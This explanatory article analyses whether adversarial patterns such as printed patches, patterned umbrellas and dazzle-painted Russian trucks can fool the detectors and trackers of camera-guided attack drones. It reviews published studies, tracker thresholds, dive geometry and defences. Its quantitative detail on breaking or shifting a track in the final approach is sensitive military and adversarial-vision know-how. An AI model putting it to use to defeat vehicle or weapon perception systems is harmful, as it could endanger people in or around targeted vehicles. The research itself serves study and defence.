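Bosello and colleagues recorded flights in an indoor hall at three light levels, averaging from 72 to 1,500 lux, with two camera settings. Automatic exposure gave brighter images with more motion blur, while a fixed exposure of 2.5 milliseconds gave darker images with little blur. Azhari's team also fixed the exposure and amplification, to keep the lighting consistent and avoid unwanted effects from automatic control. A fixed setting prevents sudden changes in exposure but can't adapt when the drone descends from sunlight into shade.

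None of these flights included an adversarial pattern, so the effect of a mid-dive exposure change on an attack is unmeasured. In tests on stationary objects, the toy-car camouflage GCAC worked well in normal light but hardly at all in low light, which gives some reason to expect an effect. A longer exposure could also help the attack by bringing the pattern's colours closer to those the designer planned for.

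### More pixels, but less time

As the drone dives from 200 to 25 metres away, the panel grows from 25 to 1,600 pixels in the image. The image can show at most two or three light-dark cycles across the panel at 200 metres, compared with at most 20 at 25 metres. If lack of detail is what stops a pattern from working, the pattern becomes more likely to work throughout the dive.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) measured such an improvement using patterns printed on umbrellas to mislead drones that follow a person. The drone's software draws a box around the person, and the drone flies closer when the box shrinks. The patterns make the software draw the box too small, so the drone approaches the umbrella. The team filmed the umbrellas with a phone from various distances and ran the tracking software on the videos. With one type of pattern, the box became smaller relative to its proper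 size as the camera came closer, which the team attributes to the higher resolution. With another type, the effect stayed almost constant because the software locked onto a single part of the design.

The same difference appeared when an operator carried a drone towards the umbrella by hand, starting from 6 to 12 metres away. The patterns that grew stronger at close range drew the drone to within half a metre in every test, and the others never did. All the patterns met the team's longest threshold, 9 metres, every time, but that result is less informative because, if the seven starting points were one metre apart, four of them were already within 9 metres.

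A late success has less value for someone trying to protect a truck. If the software loses the truck 25 metres away and the drone simply continues on its course, it still hits roughly where it was heading. Even a wrong turn has little time to take effect. With a sideways acceleration *a*, a drone at distance *d* and forward speed *v* can shift its point of impact by about

$$s=\frac{1}{2}\,a\left(\frac{d}{v}\right)^2$$

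If *a* is 10 metres per second squared, roughly the acceleration due to gravity, the shift is 56 metres from 100 metres away, 14 metres from 50 metres and 3.5 metres from 25 metres. The last shift is shorter than most trucks. The formula leaves out the drone's reaction time, so the real shifts would be smaller.

A moving truck also gains little if the attack succeeds late in the dive. If the drone loses the truck at 25 metres and the truck immediately brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it will be only 1.7 metres behind where it would otherwise have been when the drone arrives. If the drone loses it at 100 metres, the truck has 3.3 seconds. A truck travelling at 10 metres per second could stop completely in that time, about 23 metres short of where it would otherwise have been.

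Fooling the software early in the dive matters more than fooling it late, but early on the panel covers the fewest pixels and a turn blurs it most. The effect must also last until the drone is too close to correct its course, unless the drone has already turned too far away to recover. If the software loses the truck at 150 metres and finds it again at 50, for example, the drone can still correct an error of up to about 14 metres.

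Research on stop signs shows how much it can matter when an attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues used the detection rates from their roadside videos to simulate a self-driving car. The most effective existing pattern succeeded 71% of the time on average across all distances. But the car never crossed the stop line at any tested speed, because it always registered the sign before it needed to brake.

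Their improved pattern for YOLOv5 had more effect. At 35 miles per hour, the car needed about 20 metres to brake. The pattern hid the sign in nearly all frames beyond that distance, so the car crossed the line in all ten runs. At 25 miles per hour, the car could brake closer to the sign, where the pattern rarely worked, and it always stopped in time.

A pattern has to keep working for more of a drone's dive than of a car's approach to a sign. Once the car is too close to stop, detecting the sign no longer matters, but a drone can keep correcting its course until shortly before impact.

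Tests on production cars suggest another way an attack that starts working late can still fail. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four recent car models towards altered signs from about 50 metres away, at 5 miles per hour. Of 30 combinations of pattern, sign and car, 28 failed to hide the sign. Three of the cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, even if it had been visible for only one second and then hidden for a minute. On those cars, a pattern that began to work after the first detection would be too late.

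But memory probably isn't the main reason for the failures. All six attempts on the one car without memory also failed, and both successes came on a car with it. The team had computed the patterns on other models, without access to the cars' software, and many of the patterns may not have worked on that software.

### How close published flights come to a dive

The flights in *FlyTrap* are the closest published match to an approach with a printed pattern in view. In a screen recording of one flight, a consumer camera drone moved forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5, for a combined speed of 5.6. The team flew this drone ten times, starting 12 metres from the umbrella that carried the pattern. It came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never crashed. At 5.6 metres per second, a pattern 12 metres away doubles in size in the camera image in about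 1.1 seconds, as it would in the illustrative dive from 64 metres. The pattern's relative growth can therefore be realistic, but the flights don't include the long-range stage, when the pattern covers only a few pixels.

The RAND footage includes some descents towards the Jeep, but the patches didn't work in any frame, so it can't show how a dive affects a working pattern. In one close-range frame, the detector labelled the Jeep a building, which Hartnett and colleagues attribute to the change of scale. They had trained that detector on satellite images, in which vehicles look much smaller. A detector can therefore start to make mistakes near the end of an approach even if no pattern is causing them.

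A dive trial would therefore also need footage of the same vehicle without the pattern, which is hard to match even at a fixed height. Woo and Lee compare average scores with and without a patch because small changes in viewpoint, light, vehicle position and camera movement make comparisons between individual frames unreliable. In a dive, an average over the whole flight would mix views at 5 pixels with views at 40, so researchers would have to compare frames taken from similar distances. They could estimate the distance from the vehicle's apparent size, much as Shrestha and colleagues used the known size of a model vehicle to work out the effective altitude of their photographs.

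A trial would also need many dives. One dive in the example provides 175 frames between 200 and 25 metres, but the frames share the same direction, weather and vehicle, so they are far from independent. If a pattern failed in every one of 20 independent dives, its true success rate per dive could still be as high as 14%, based on the same 95% limit as in the test with model vehicles.

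## Does fooling single frames mislead a camera that steers towards its target?

Fooling single frames is usually not enough to mislead the camera. A camera-guided drone steers by a track that its software builds over many frames, and the software can bridge gaps in which the detector misses the target. To mislead the drone, a pattern has to hide the target long enough to break the track, or pull the track off the target. A per-frame success rate doesn't measure whether a pattern does either. In tests of whole systems, some patterns with high per-frame rates did not change a vehicle's behaviour, while others with modest rates brought a drone within arm's reach.

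### From choosing a target to steering

In camera guidance, a person or a detector first chooses the target. A tracker then locates the target in each new image, and the flight controller turns the drone to keep the target where it should be in the picture.

Many drones use a single-object tracker, which can follow a target without needing to classify it, for example as a truck. When tracking starts, the tracker stores a small picture of the target, called the template. In each new frame, it searches the area around the target's last position for the best match to the template and outputs a box with a confidence score.

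The controller converts the position of the box into an angle. If the centre of the box is *u* pixels from the centre of the image, and the focal length is *f* pixels, the target lies off the camera's axis by

$$\psi=\arctan\frac{u}{f}$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a target 100 pixels from the centre of the image is 5.7 degrees off the camera's axis. The controller turns the drone to reduce this angle, then repeats the calculation with the next frame. A drone that follows a person also uses the size of the box to keep its distance, but one that dives at a truck can steer by direction alone.

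Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an intercepted video from a Ukrainian attack drone. A pilot flew the drone by watching its camera feed, and the radio link dropped out several times. After 56 seconds, the screen showed that the drone was waiting for someone to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the message changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flew to the chosen point without further input. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that software on a Swedish drone chose the target itself, with the help of a map drawn by a person.

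### Hiding from the search or breaking the track

The roof decals and car patches in the flight trials are meant to disrupt the search for a target by stopping a detector from reporting the vehicle. They can't prevent a pilot from choosing the vehicle on a screen, and a garish pattern may help the pilot notice it.

Whether such a pattern also disrupts tracking depends on the tracker. Some systems run a detector on every frame, and the tracker links the detector's boxes into a path. If the pattern hides the truck from the detector, this kind of tracker gets no new boxes for it. A single-object tracker looks for a match with its template, so there is no particular reason to expect a pattern designed to lower a detector's score for trucks to fool it. If the truck already carries the pattern when tracking starts, the pattern becomes part of the template, and its bold shapes may make the truck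 easier to follow.

A single-object tracker may not recover from a mistake. In *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026), digital changes to the search area made a tracker's box drift off targets in drone footage and stay off them. This area moves with the box, so the target can end up outside the search area.

Trackers also rely on objects moving smoothly from one frame to the next. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) exploited this by using sound to disturb a drone's stabilised camera mount. In simulation, the tracker switched to another object in 75.0% of trials and lost the target in a further 18.6%. The attack used no printed pattern, and the team chose the disturbances to do as much harm as possible, but it shows that camera movement alone can break a track. A trial of a pattern in a dive would therefore also need dives without the pattern for comparison.

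### Why a per-frame rate doesn't give the chance of losing the target

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* how trackers in self-driving cars handle missed detections. The tracker starts a track after *H* detections in a row and deletes it after *R* misses in a row. During a gap, a Kalman filter predicts the object's position from its last estimated speed. At 30 frames per second, one recommended setting is *H* = 6 and *R* = 60, so the tracker can bridge a gap of almost two seconds.

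Suppose a pattern hides a truck in a fraction *p* of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The chance that a particular run of *R* frames are all misses is

$$p^{R}$$

If *p* is 70%, the chance is 2.8% for a run of 10 frames and 0.002% for a run of 30. But a run could start at many points in a long dive, so the table gives the chance of at least one long enough run in 175 frames, the number in the illustrative dive from 200 to 25 metres.

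| Share of frames in which the detector misses the truck | Chance of losing the track if the limit is 10 misses in a row | Chance if the limit is 30 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 70% | 79% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 99% | 4% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 53% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The same 70% rate can therefore mean a lost track in most dives or in almost none, depending on the tracker's limit.

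Successive frames show nearly the same view, so they are not independent. Three patterns could each hide the truck in about 70% of frames, yet affect a tracker with a limit of 30 consecutive misses differently. The first repeatedly works for 21 frames and then fails for 9, so it never breaks the track. The second works throughout any dive from 70% of directions and never from the rest, so it breaks the track in 70% of dives. The third fails for the first 53 frames and works for the remaining 122, so it breaks the track every time, about 117 metres from the truck.

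The system may recover after losing the track, since under the recommended setting six detections in a row, which take a fifth of a second, would start a new one. But a track that continues through a gap in detections can still be wrong. If the truck brakes at 5 metres per second squared as the gap begins, it will be 2.5 metres behind the predicted position after one second.

Jia and colleagues estimate that an attack which only hides the object must succeed in more than 98% of frames to defeat a limit of 60 consecutive missed frames. They base this on 59 successes out of 60, which is only a rough guide. If frames are independent, an attack with that success rate would hide the object for all 60 frames of a given run only 36% of the time. An attack with a much lower average success rate could produce such a run if the misses are correlated.

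They also found an attack that needs far fewer frames. It removes the object's box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker mistakes the false box for the object and calculates a false sideways speed. When the attack stops, the track keeps moving in the wrong direction, and the object's real box no longer matches it. In 20 clips of road traffic, the attack needed two or three frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded almost every time, whereas hiding the object for less than the tracker's limit succeeded at most about 25% of the time.

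The tracker's memory, which normally covers gaps in detection, prolonged the error. But Jia and colleagues edited recorded video and computed the patch for the frames they attacked. A printed pattern can't change between frames, so it would have to shift the box in a useful direction from whatever view the camera had.

### A poster behind the target

Wiyatno and Xu (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, tested fixed patterns with a real drone. They computed colourful textures to fool GOTURN, a tracker that compares each frame with the one before, and displayed them on a 50-inch television. A small drone filmed a person walking in front of the screen. The textures were meant to make the tracker's box move from the person to the screen and stay there.

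| Drone | Runs | Box stayed on the texture | Weaker effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 80 | 57 (71%) | 13 (16%) | 10 (13%) |
| Following the person | 18 | 6 (33%) | 5 (28%) | 7 (39%) |

The attack succeeded less than half as often when the tracker steered the drone. The difference is too large to be explained by chance if the runs were independent. Wiyatno and Xu report that the tracker's box often jumped briefly to the texture, but momentum kept the drone moving and the tracker found the person again. They also blame motion blur, uneven light and reflections that changed as the camera moved, none of which they had included in the optimisation.

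Even the stationary result came from favourable conditions. Before each set of tests, the two researchers measured how the camera rendered the screen's colours and corrected the images accordingly. In simulation, halving the size of the poster made the attack fail.

### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

In Wiyatno and Xu's test, the drone's movement tended to correct the error. *FlyTrap*, Xie and colleagues' study of patterned umbrellas, exploits such movement instead. When the pattern shrinks the tracker's box, the drone moves closer to restore the box's size.

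The team derives the drone's final distance from the relation between size and distance in an image. A person of height *sₕ* at the starting distance *d₀* is *f sₕ / d₀* pixels tall. At a distance *d*, an umbrella of width *sᵤ* is *f sᵤ / d* pixels wide, and the tracker draws a box that measures a fraction *r* of that. The drone stops when the new box is as large as the old one, which gives

$$d=\lambda\,r\,d_0,\qquad \lambda=\frac{s_u}{s_h}$$

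For a person 1.8 metres tall with a 1.2-metre umbrella, λ is two-thirds. If the drone starts 12 metres away and the box is half as wide as the umbrella, the drone stops 4 metres away. The paper defines *r* as a ratio of areas but uses it here as a ratio of lengths. For a box with half the umbrella's *area*, *r* should be replaced by its square root in the formula, and the drone would stop 5.7 metres away.

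If *r* stays constant, the drone stops partway, but if *r* keeps falling as the camera gets closer, each move forward causes another. To keep *r* falling, the team simulated the drone's approach during optimisation and trained the pattern on the whole series of views.

They compared the patterns digitally with a printed human figure, a photograph of the person the drone was following. A frame counted as a success if the box lay inside the umbrella, was small enough and had high enough confidence. Each score below is the success rate averaged over many size and confidence limits.

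| Tracker | Printed human figure | Pattern without simulated approach | Pattern with simulated approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3% | 42.0% | 78.7% |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 37.2% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 24.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 35.5% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
| Average | 36.0% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

Without the simulated approach, the pattern's average was slightly lower than the photograph's, so the simulation accounts for the pattern's whole advantage. That advantage also varied, and the photograph did a little better against one tracker. With people and places the team had not used for optimisation, the average fell to 34.0% for the pattern and 12.6% for the photograph.

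These scores aren't the chance of drawing a drone in. The pattern for SiamRPN with ResNet scored only 50.8%, yet it brought the drone to within half a metre in all seven physical approaches. This is partly because the score is strict. A box that always covered half of the umbrella would score only about 50%, even though it would reliably bring the drone closer.

An operator carried the drone by hand in those approaches, so they tested the feedback between distance and box size but not the tilt, vibration and delays of flight. The team also flew three consumer drones, without access to their software. Only one umbrella worked on them, with a pattern that vaguely resembled a standing person. In ten flights each, the DJI Neo came within half a metre six times and the HoverAir X1 eight times, though both started only about 2 metres away. The larger DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away,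 never came that close. None of the three reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests, so the pattern caused the effect.

In phone videos, the patterns worked up to 20 metres away, about the farthest such drones follow people, and several umbrellas still worked at 30 to 40 metres. The team varied brightness, contrast and colour during optimisation but doesn't report physical results for different levels of light. The umbrella also has to point at the drone. In digital tests, the patterns tolerated aiming errors of about 10 degrees but became much less effective at 30 degrees.

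### What carries over to a diving drone

*FlyTrap* shows that a printed pattern can hold a tracker's box through a continuous approach, including in real flight. It also shows that optimising for the whole approach works better than optimising for separate views. Both findings are relevant to a dive.

A smaller bounding box won't change a diving drone's course if the centre of the box stays in the same place, because the drone is already closing in. If the box shrinks to a panel at one end of an 8-metre truck, the aim point moves by up to 4 metres but remains on the truck. A smaller box would matter more if the drone used the box's size to estimate the remaining distance, for example to time a last manoeuvre.

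The tracker's box has to move off the vehicle to cause a miss. Wiyatno and Xu's poster is closer to this case because it stood apart from the person, but it worked in only a third of the runs in which the drone was moving. In both studies, the tracker locked on to an ordinary-looking person before the pattern took effect, whereas a truck with a painted roof would carry its pattern from the start. A truck's roof also always faces the sky, so it can't be turned towards an approaching drone as an umbrella can.

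### What happened when researchers tested whole cars

Driving researchers have spent longer studying the gap between fooling a model and fooling a vehicle. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) calls a test of the detector alone "model-level" and a test of whether the error changes the car's behaviour "system-level". In the stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues, existing patterns often hid the sign from the detector, but the simulated car still stopped every time.

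That result depends on the car's settings. Wang and colleagues repeated the test at 35 miles per hour with one of the existing patterns and different rules for tracking and braking. With gentle braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared, the car crossed the stop line in 20% of runs when the tracker's limit was six misses and in 50% when it was five. With hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, the car never crossed the line at either limit.

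A car that brakes gently from that speed needs about 36 metres to stop, so it has to detect the sign from further away. At that distance, the detector missed even a clean sign in most frames. Some of the violations might therefore have happened without the pattern, and the study doesn't report how often they happened with a clean sign in these settings.

The team also tested T-shirts meant to hide pedestrians. The simulated car hit a pedestrian wearing an existing design in about 47% of runs, and one wearing a version optimised for the car's braking distance in about 82%. High per-frame success rates can therefore make the whole system fail, although this test also lacks results for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes.

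The simulation removed detections at random, at the rate measured for each range of distances. It therefore treated frames as independent, which is a weakness in all of these results. A real pattern might do less harm than the simulation suggests if it failed in short bursts, or more if it worked without interruption.

Later results are mixed. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on planners that go directly from sensor data to a driving path. On recorded drives, the patches raised the rate at which one planner came dangerously close to a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%, but affected another planner much less. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason to test attacks on real hardware. It also cites a study in which patches on the road made lane-keeping software leave its lane before a driver could react. Lane keeping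 is more like drone guidance than stopping at a sign is, because the software steers continuously using camera images, so a steady error can build up.

### Why a fooled detector need not mean a miss

A human operator can choose a target that the detector doesn't report, and can select it again if the tracker loses it. Xie and colleagues give this as a reason breaking a track may disable a drone only temporarily. But the operator needs a working video link and enough time. If the operator takes two seconds to respond, a drone diving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time. Jamming may already have cut the link by then, and that risk is one reason drones use automatic guidance.

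A drone that loses sight of its target can also hold its course towards the target's last known position, because its inertial sensors measure its rotation and acceleration. If it loses a parked truck at 50 metres and its heading is accurate to within one degree, it will arrive less than 0.9 metres from its aim point. From 150 metres, the error could be 2.6 metres, about the width of a truck. Wind and movement of the truck would add to the error. Wiyatno and Xu recommend inertial sensors and satellite positioning as backups for commercial trackers, but Euromaidan Press doesn't describe what the Ukrainian drone does if its lock fails.

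Software can also check whether the track itself is plausible. Xie and colleagues tried a defence called PercepGuard, which raises an alarm if the last ten boxes don't behave like those of a pedestrian. It raised an alarm for 60.7% of the ordinary umbrella attacks, on average, but for only 2.8% of those with patterns designed to evade it.

A second sensor may be harder to fool with the same print. Wang and colleagues suggest checking a car's camera against lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A thermal camera is another option, since it picks up little of a printed pattern's colour. How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose a pattern makes the ordinary camera miss a truck in 80% of frames, a thermal camera misses it in 10%, and the errors are independent. The system then misses the truck in 8% of frames if a detection by either camera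 is enough, but in 82% if both must detect it, which is slightly worse than the ordinary camera alone.

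## What does the dazzle paint on Russian trucks show?

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted with black-and-white stripes began to appear on social media. The paint is the closest thing yet to a wartime test of whether a pattern can protect a vehicle from a camera-guided drone, but nobody has published results. Researchers compute the patterns in laboratory studies to fool a detector. There is no evidence that anyone did so for the trucks, and the stripes may simply make them look unfamiliar.

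### What the photographs show and what people infer

The trucks are heavy Ural and KAMAZ models, according to *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026). One design has fairly straight stripes, and the other has swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres. The white paint may be directly over the usual dark green, or over black in places.

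The explanation for the paint comes from Russian bloggers and news sites and from outside experts, not from the photographs. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) describes the stripes on one KAMAZ as a measure against the cameras of the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply routes, but cites only "available information". A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, also names the Hornet. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, told France 24 that the aim was almost certainly to complicate drone targeting. His inference is reasonable, because bold stripes make little sense as camouflage against people.

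The name comes from the dazzle paint that the British navy introduced in 1917, whose angular shapes made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed through a periscope. A detector doesn't use those estimates to recognise a truck, and a tracker calculates movement from the positions of its bounding boxes, so the paint's success at sea is weak evidence of whether it will work on trucks. Newdick suggests that the trucks' paint is meant to prevent detection while a drone searches for targets, rather than to break its lock in the final approach.

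Reports are vague about how common the paint is. In June, Euromaidan Press's *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* described striped trucks as increasingly common, based on pictures from social media. In July, Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) still described the stripes as a current tactic. Neither counts the painted trucks or measures the paint's effect, and no published evidence appears to show that the Russian army has adopted the paint widely or given it up.

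### An unfamiliar pattern is not an optimised one

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, explains the likely mechanism in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), published by his own Radionavigation Laboratory. He says the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images a model was trained on. A detector trained on thousands of plain green trucks may rely on their colour, their dark windows or their round black tyres. White stripes across all of these features remove some of the evidence it uses.

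That makes the detector's output less predictable, but not necessarily wrong. The score for a striped truck might fall below the threshold, barely change or rise, because nobody chose the stripes for their effect on the score. An optimised pattern comes from a long search for a lower score, so it can exploit weaknesses that someone painting stripes by hand would be unlikely to find by chance.

Wang and colleagues measured the difference by testing ARMOR on drone footage of a car park with digitally added patches. The table gives the average confidence with which three detectors identified the cars: the original, one fine-tuned on ordinary images of the site, and one trained with ARMOR.

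| Patch on the cars | Original detector | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Random pattern | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Optimised against the original detector | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Optimised against the detector in that column | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

An unfamiliar pattern was not enough to hide a car in that test. The random pattern was as new to the fine-tuned detector as the optimised ones, but it lowered confidence by only 0.01, while the patch optimised against that detector lowered it by 0.51.

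Dazzle paint covers nearly the whole truck, whereas a roof patch leaves a car's outline, windows and wheels unchanged. Trucks may also be easier to hide than cars. In digital tests by Samridha Shrestha's team, random noise alone produced most of the optimised patch's effect on trucks. Whole-truck stripes could therefore hide trucks better than the car-park figures suggest, though nobody seems to have tested them.

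In 2023, Russian crews laid tyres across the wings of parked bombers, an earlier measure that also relied on changing an object's appearance without a computed pattern. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that tyres made it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. She gave no error rates, but her comment suggests that an unfamiliar appearance can sometimes be enough to disrupt recognition.

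However, Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian news site, reports that the pro-war Russian Telegram channel Two Majors informally tested the AI services Perplexity, Gemini and Grok on the striped KAMAZ. The channel said all three easily recognised both the truck and the camouflage. This is weak evidence about drones, because the models behind those services are far larger than a detector that has to run on a drone and were probably trained on images of many more kinds of painted vehicle. The optimised camouflage made by Lou's group also had much less effect on two large general-purpose models than on the detector it was made for.

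### Why broad stripes should survive distance and blur

The argument for stripes is that a camera can still record them when it can no longer record fine texture. No one has measured this on the trucks, so this estimate relies on optics. It uses the illustrative diving camera, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and assumes that the stripes are 30 centimetres wide and that an optimised texture has blotches 5 centimetres wide. One light-dark cycle is then 60 centimetres long for the stripes and 10 for the texture. If both patterns are treated as smooth waves, the sensor's averaging leaves the following contrast.

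| Distance | Stripes: pixels per cycle | Stripes: contrast left | Texture: pixels per cycle | Texture: contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 3 | 83% | 0.5 | None |
| 100 m | 6 | 95% | 1 | None |
| 50 m | 12 | 99% | 2 | 64% |
| 25 m | 24 | Almost 100% | 4 | 90% |

The camera records the stripes throughout the dive but the texture only in about the last 50 metres. The turn into the dive smears the image by 8.7 pixels, which weakens the texture more than the stripes. At 25 metres, the stripes keep 80% of their remaining contrast along the direction of the smear, and the texture keeps 8%. At 100 metres, even the stripes keep only about a fifth, with light and dark swapped. Vertical stripes on the side of a truck would keep more contrast when a drone drops its nose, because the smear then runs along them.

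White and dark green also differ greatly in lightness, so the pattern would still show after a small change of tint or through a black-and-white camera. Because the paint covers all sides, the stripes would be visible to a drone's camera from any direction.

The stripes could reach the detector without misleading it. The truck's outline and shadow also survive distance and blur, and they help the detector. Other broad shapes have the same advantage as the stripes, including the optimised ones that Cheng's group used for long range. Beyond about 300 metres, this camera would have fewer than two pixels for each cycle of the stripes, and the paint would start to blend into a single middle tone. The truck would then look like an ordinary one in a lighter colour, so any confusion the stripes caused should disappear.

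The same contrast makes a truck easier for a person to see. A dark green truck can blend into trees or a muddy verge, but sharp white stripes are rare in the countryside. An operator who notices them can recognise the truck at once, even without having seen a striped one before. Newdick concludes that the paint is only useful where Ukrainians are unlikely to be watching, including through a drone's camera. On a pale, open road the stripes may make less difference, because a moving green truck stands out there anyway.

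### How long could the paint work?

Humphreys expects any one design to have "a brief shelf life". Ukrainian developers would need to retrain their model on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and Russian crews could then change the design, forcing them to retrain it again. *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's report for the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, attributes the same view to AI experts. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, told the broadcaster that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers adapt to it.

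ARMOR partly tests this claim. In the main experiment, the team trained detectors on 780 images from a camera above a side street and tested them on 63 others, adding one part of their method at a time.

| Training | Confidence with no patch | With a patch made for the original detector | With a patch made for the newly trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
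| Random patches placed on the cars | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Also a phase with everything outside the cars' boxes blacked out | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Also a final phase that mixes blacked-out and full images (complete ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the detector's confidence was only 0.14 against a patch optimised to attack it, well below the usual threshold of 0.50. With ARMOR's training, confidence was 0.62 against a patch optimised for the ARMOR-trained detector. The blacked-out backgrounds made the largest difference, but on their own they also caused many false detections, which the final phase mostly removed. When the team changed how they computed the attack, the strongest version reduced ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, just below the threshold.

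The fine-tuning images behind the 0.14 result showed cars without patches, so the detector had no chance to learn the pattern. The result therefore doesn't prove that retraining fails against paint. Retraining in Humphreys's sense would include pictures of the painted trucks. Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which the defender trains on attacks computed against the model, and found it very unstable, with poor results. But adversarial training is harder than learning one fixed design that anyone can photograph.

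The 0.14 also overstates how well the patch hid the cars. The fine-tuned detector's average precision was still 95%, so the cars' scores, though low, mostly remained above those of false boxes. A defender could have recovered most of the cars by lowering the threshold, without retraining the detector. Over open country, with more objects that resemble vehicles, a lower threshold would probably produce more false alarms than on one street.

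The results suggest that paint nobody has optimised would not work for long. If the stripes work only because a detector wasn't trained on them, training it on enough striped trucks should remove most of the effect. An attacker with access to the retrained model could compute a new pattern against it, as Wang and colleagues did, but a crew without that access could only guess at one. Maurin (2026) makes a similar argument about decoys in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*. He writes that a fake may work at first, but a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise it. He runs a company that develops decoys, and he describes their effects on automated classifiers as hypotheses.

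Defenders may not need to wait for photographs. In ARMOR, training with random patches raised confidence from 0.14 to 0.25, even though those patches were unlike the optimised ones. They could do something similar by adding many invented stripes and swirls to existing pictures of trucks. If that taught the detector to ignore paint in general, changing from stripes to swirls would help the Russian side little.

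It may not be so easy. Blacking out the background makes a detector depend more on the vehicle's appearance, which whole-body paint changes. ARMOR's detector was also the least confident of the three at detecting unpatched toy cars filmed with motion blur. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, warned France 24 that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern could mistake a logo on a civilian vehicle for that pattern. For a weapon, that error may be worse than missing a truck.

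White paint is cheap, but to adapt to it, developers have to collect or simulate new images, label them, retrain the model and load it onto the drones. Moore said of the tyres that such tricks could make programmers spend a lot of time for little gain. But a detector that has learned the stripes may find painted trucks more easily than green ones. Newdick points out that developers could train drones to search for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it.

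### What pictures from the field can't settle

Both sides have made claims about whether the paint works, but neither has published figures. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, as saying that the paint will not prevent his forces from destroying the trucks. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Some pro-war Russian bloggers also doubt the paint, and their doubts carry more weight because they have less reason to belittle their own side's measures, but they offer only opinions.

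Researchers would need hit rates for painted and unpainted trucks on similar roads to measure the paint's effect. Videos of strikes can't provide them, because the units that release the footage choose what to show and seldom publish misses. Kyiv Independent (2026) counted more than fifty strikes in footage released by Azov, a Ukrainian unit that flies Hornets. Even a complete record of that size would be too small to show whether the paint works. If 4% of trucks were painted, about two of fifty struck trucks would be painted if the paint made no difference, and about one if it halved a truck's risk. Nobody has published the share of trucks that are painted. Crews may also paint the trucks that use the most dangerous roads, which would make the paint look less effective than it is.

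The photographs also don't show which detector a drone uses, what images its developers trained it on, whether they have updated it since May, or what type of camera the drone carries. Defense Express, a Ukrainian defence news outlet cited by UNITED24 Media, says that paint would not affect thermal sensors. But Nick Reynolds, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told France 24 that the result would depend partly on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

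A picture of a burning truck also can't show who chose it as a target. Brave1 says that a human authorises every strike, and Euromaidan Press reports that the Hornet's operators can confirm or change targets that the software has already picked out. But George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, says in Modern Ghana's *Ukraine: How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the drone can select a truck by itself, without a connection to the pilot. If a person picked out a striped truck on a screen and steered the drone into it, the strike doesn't show whether the stripes fooled the software.
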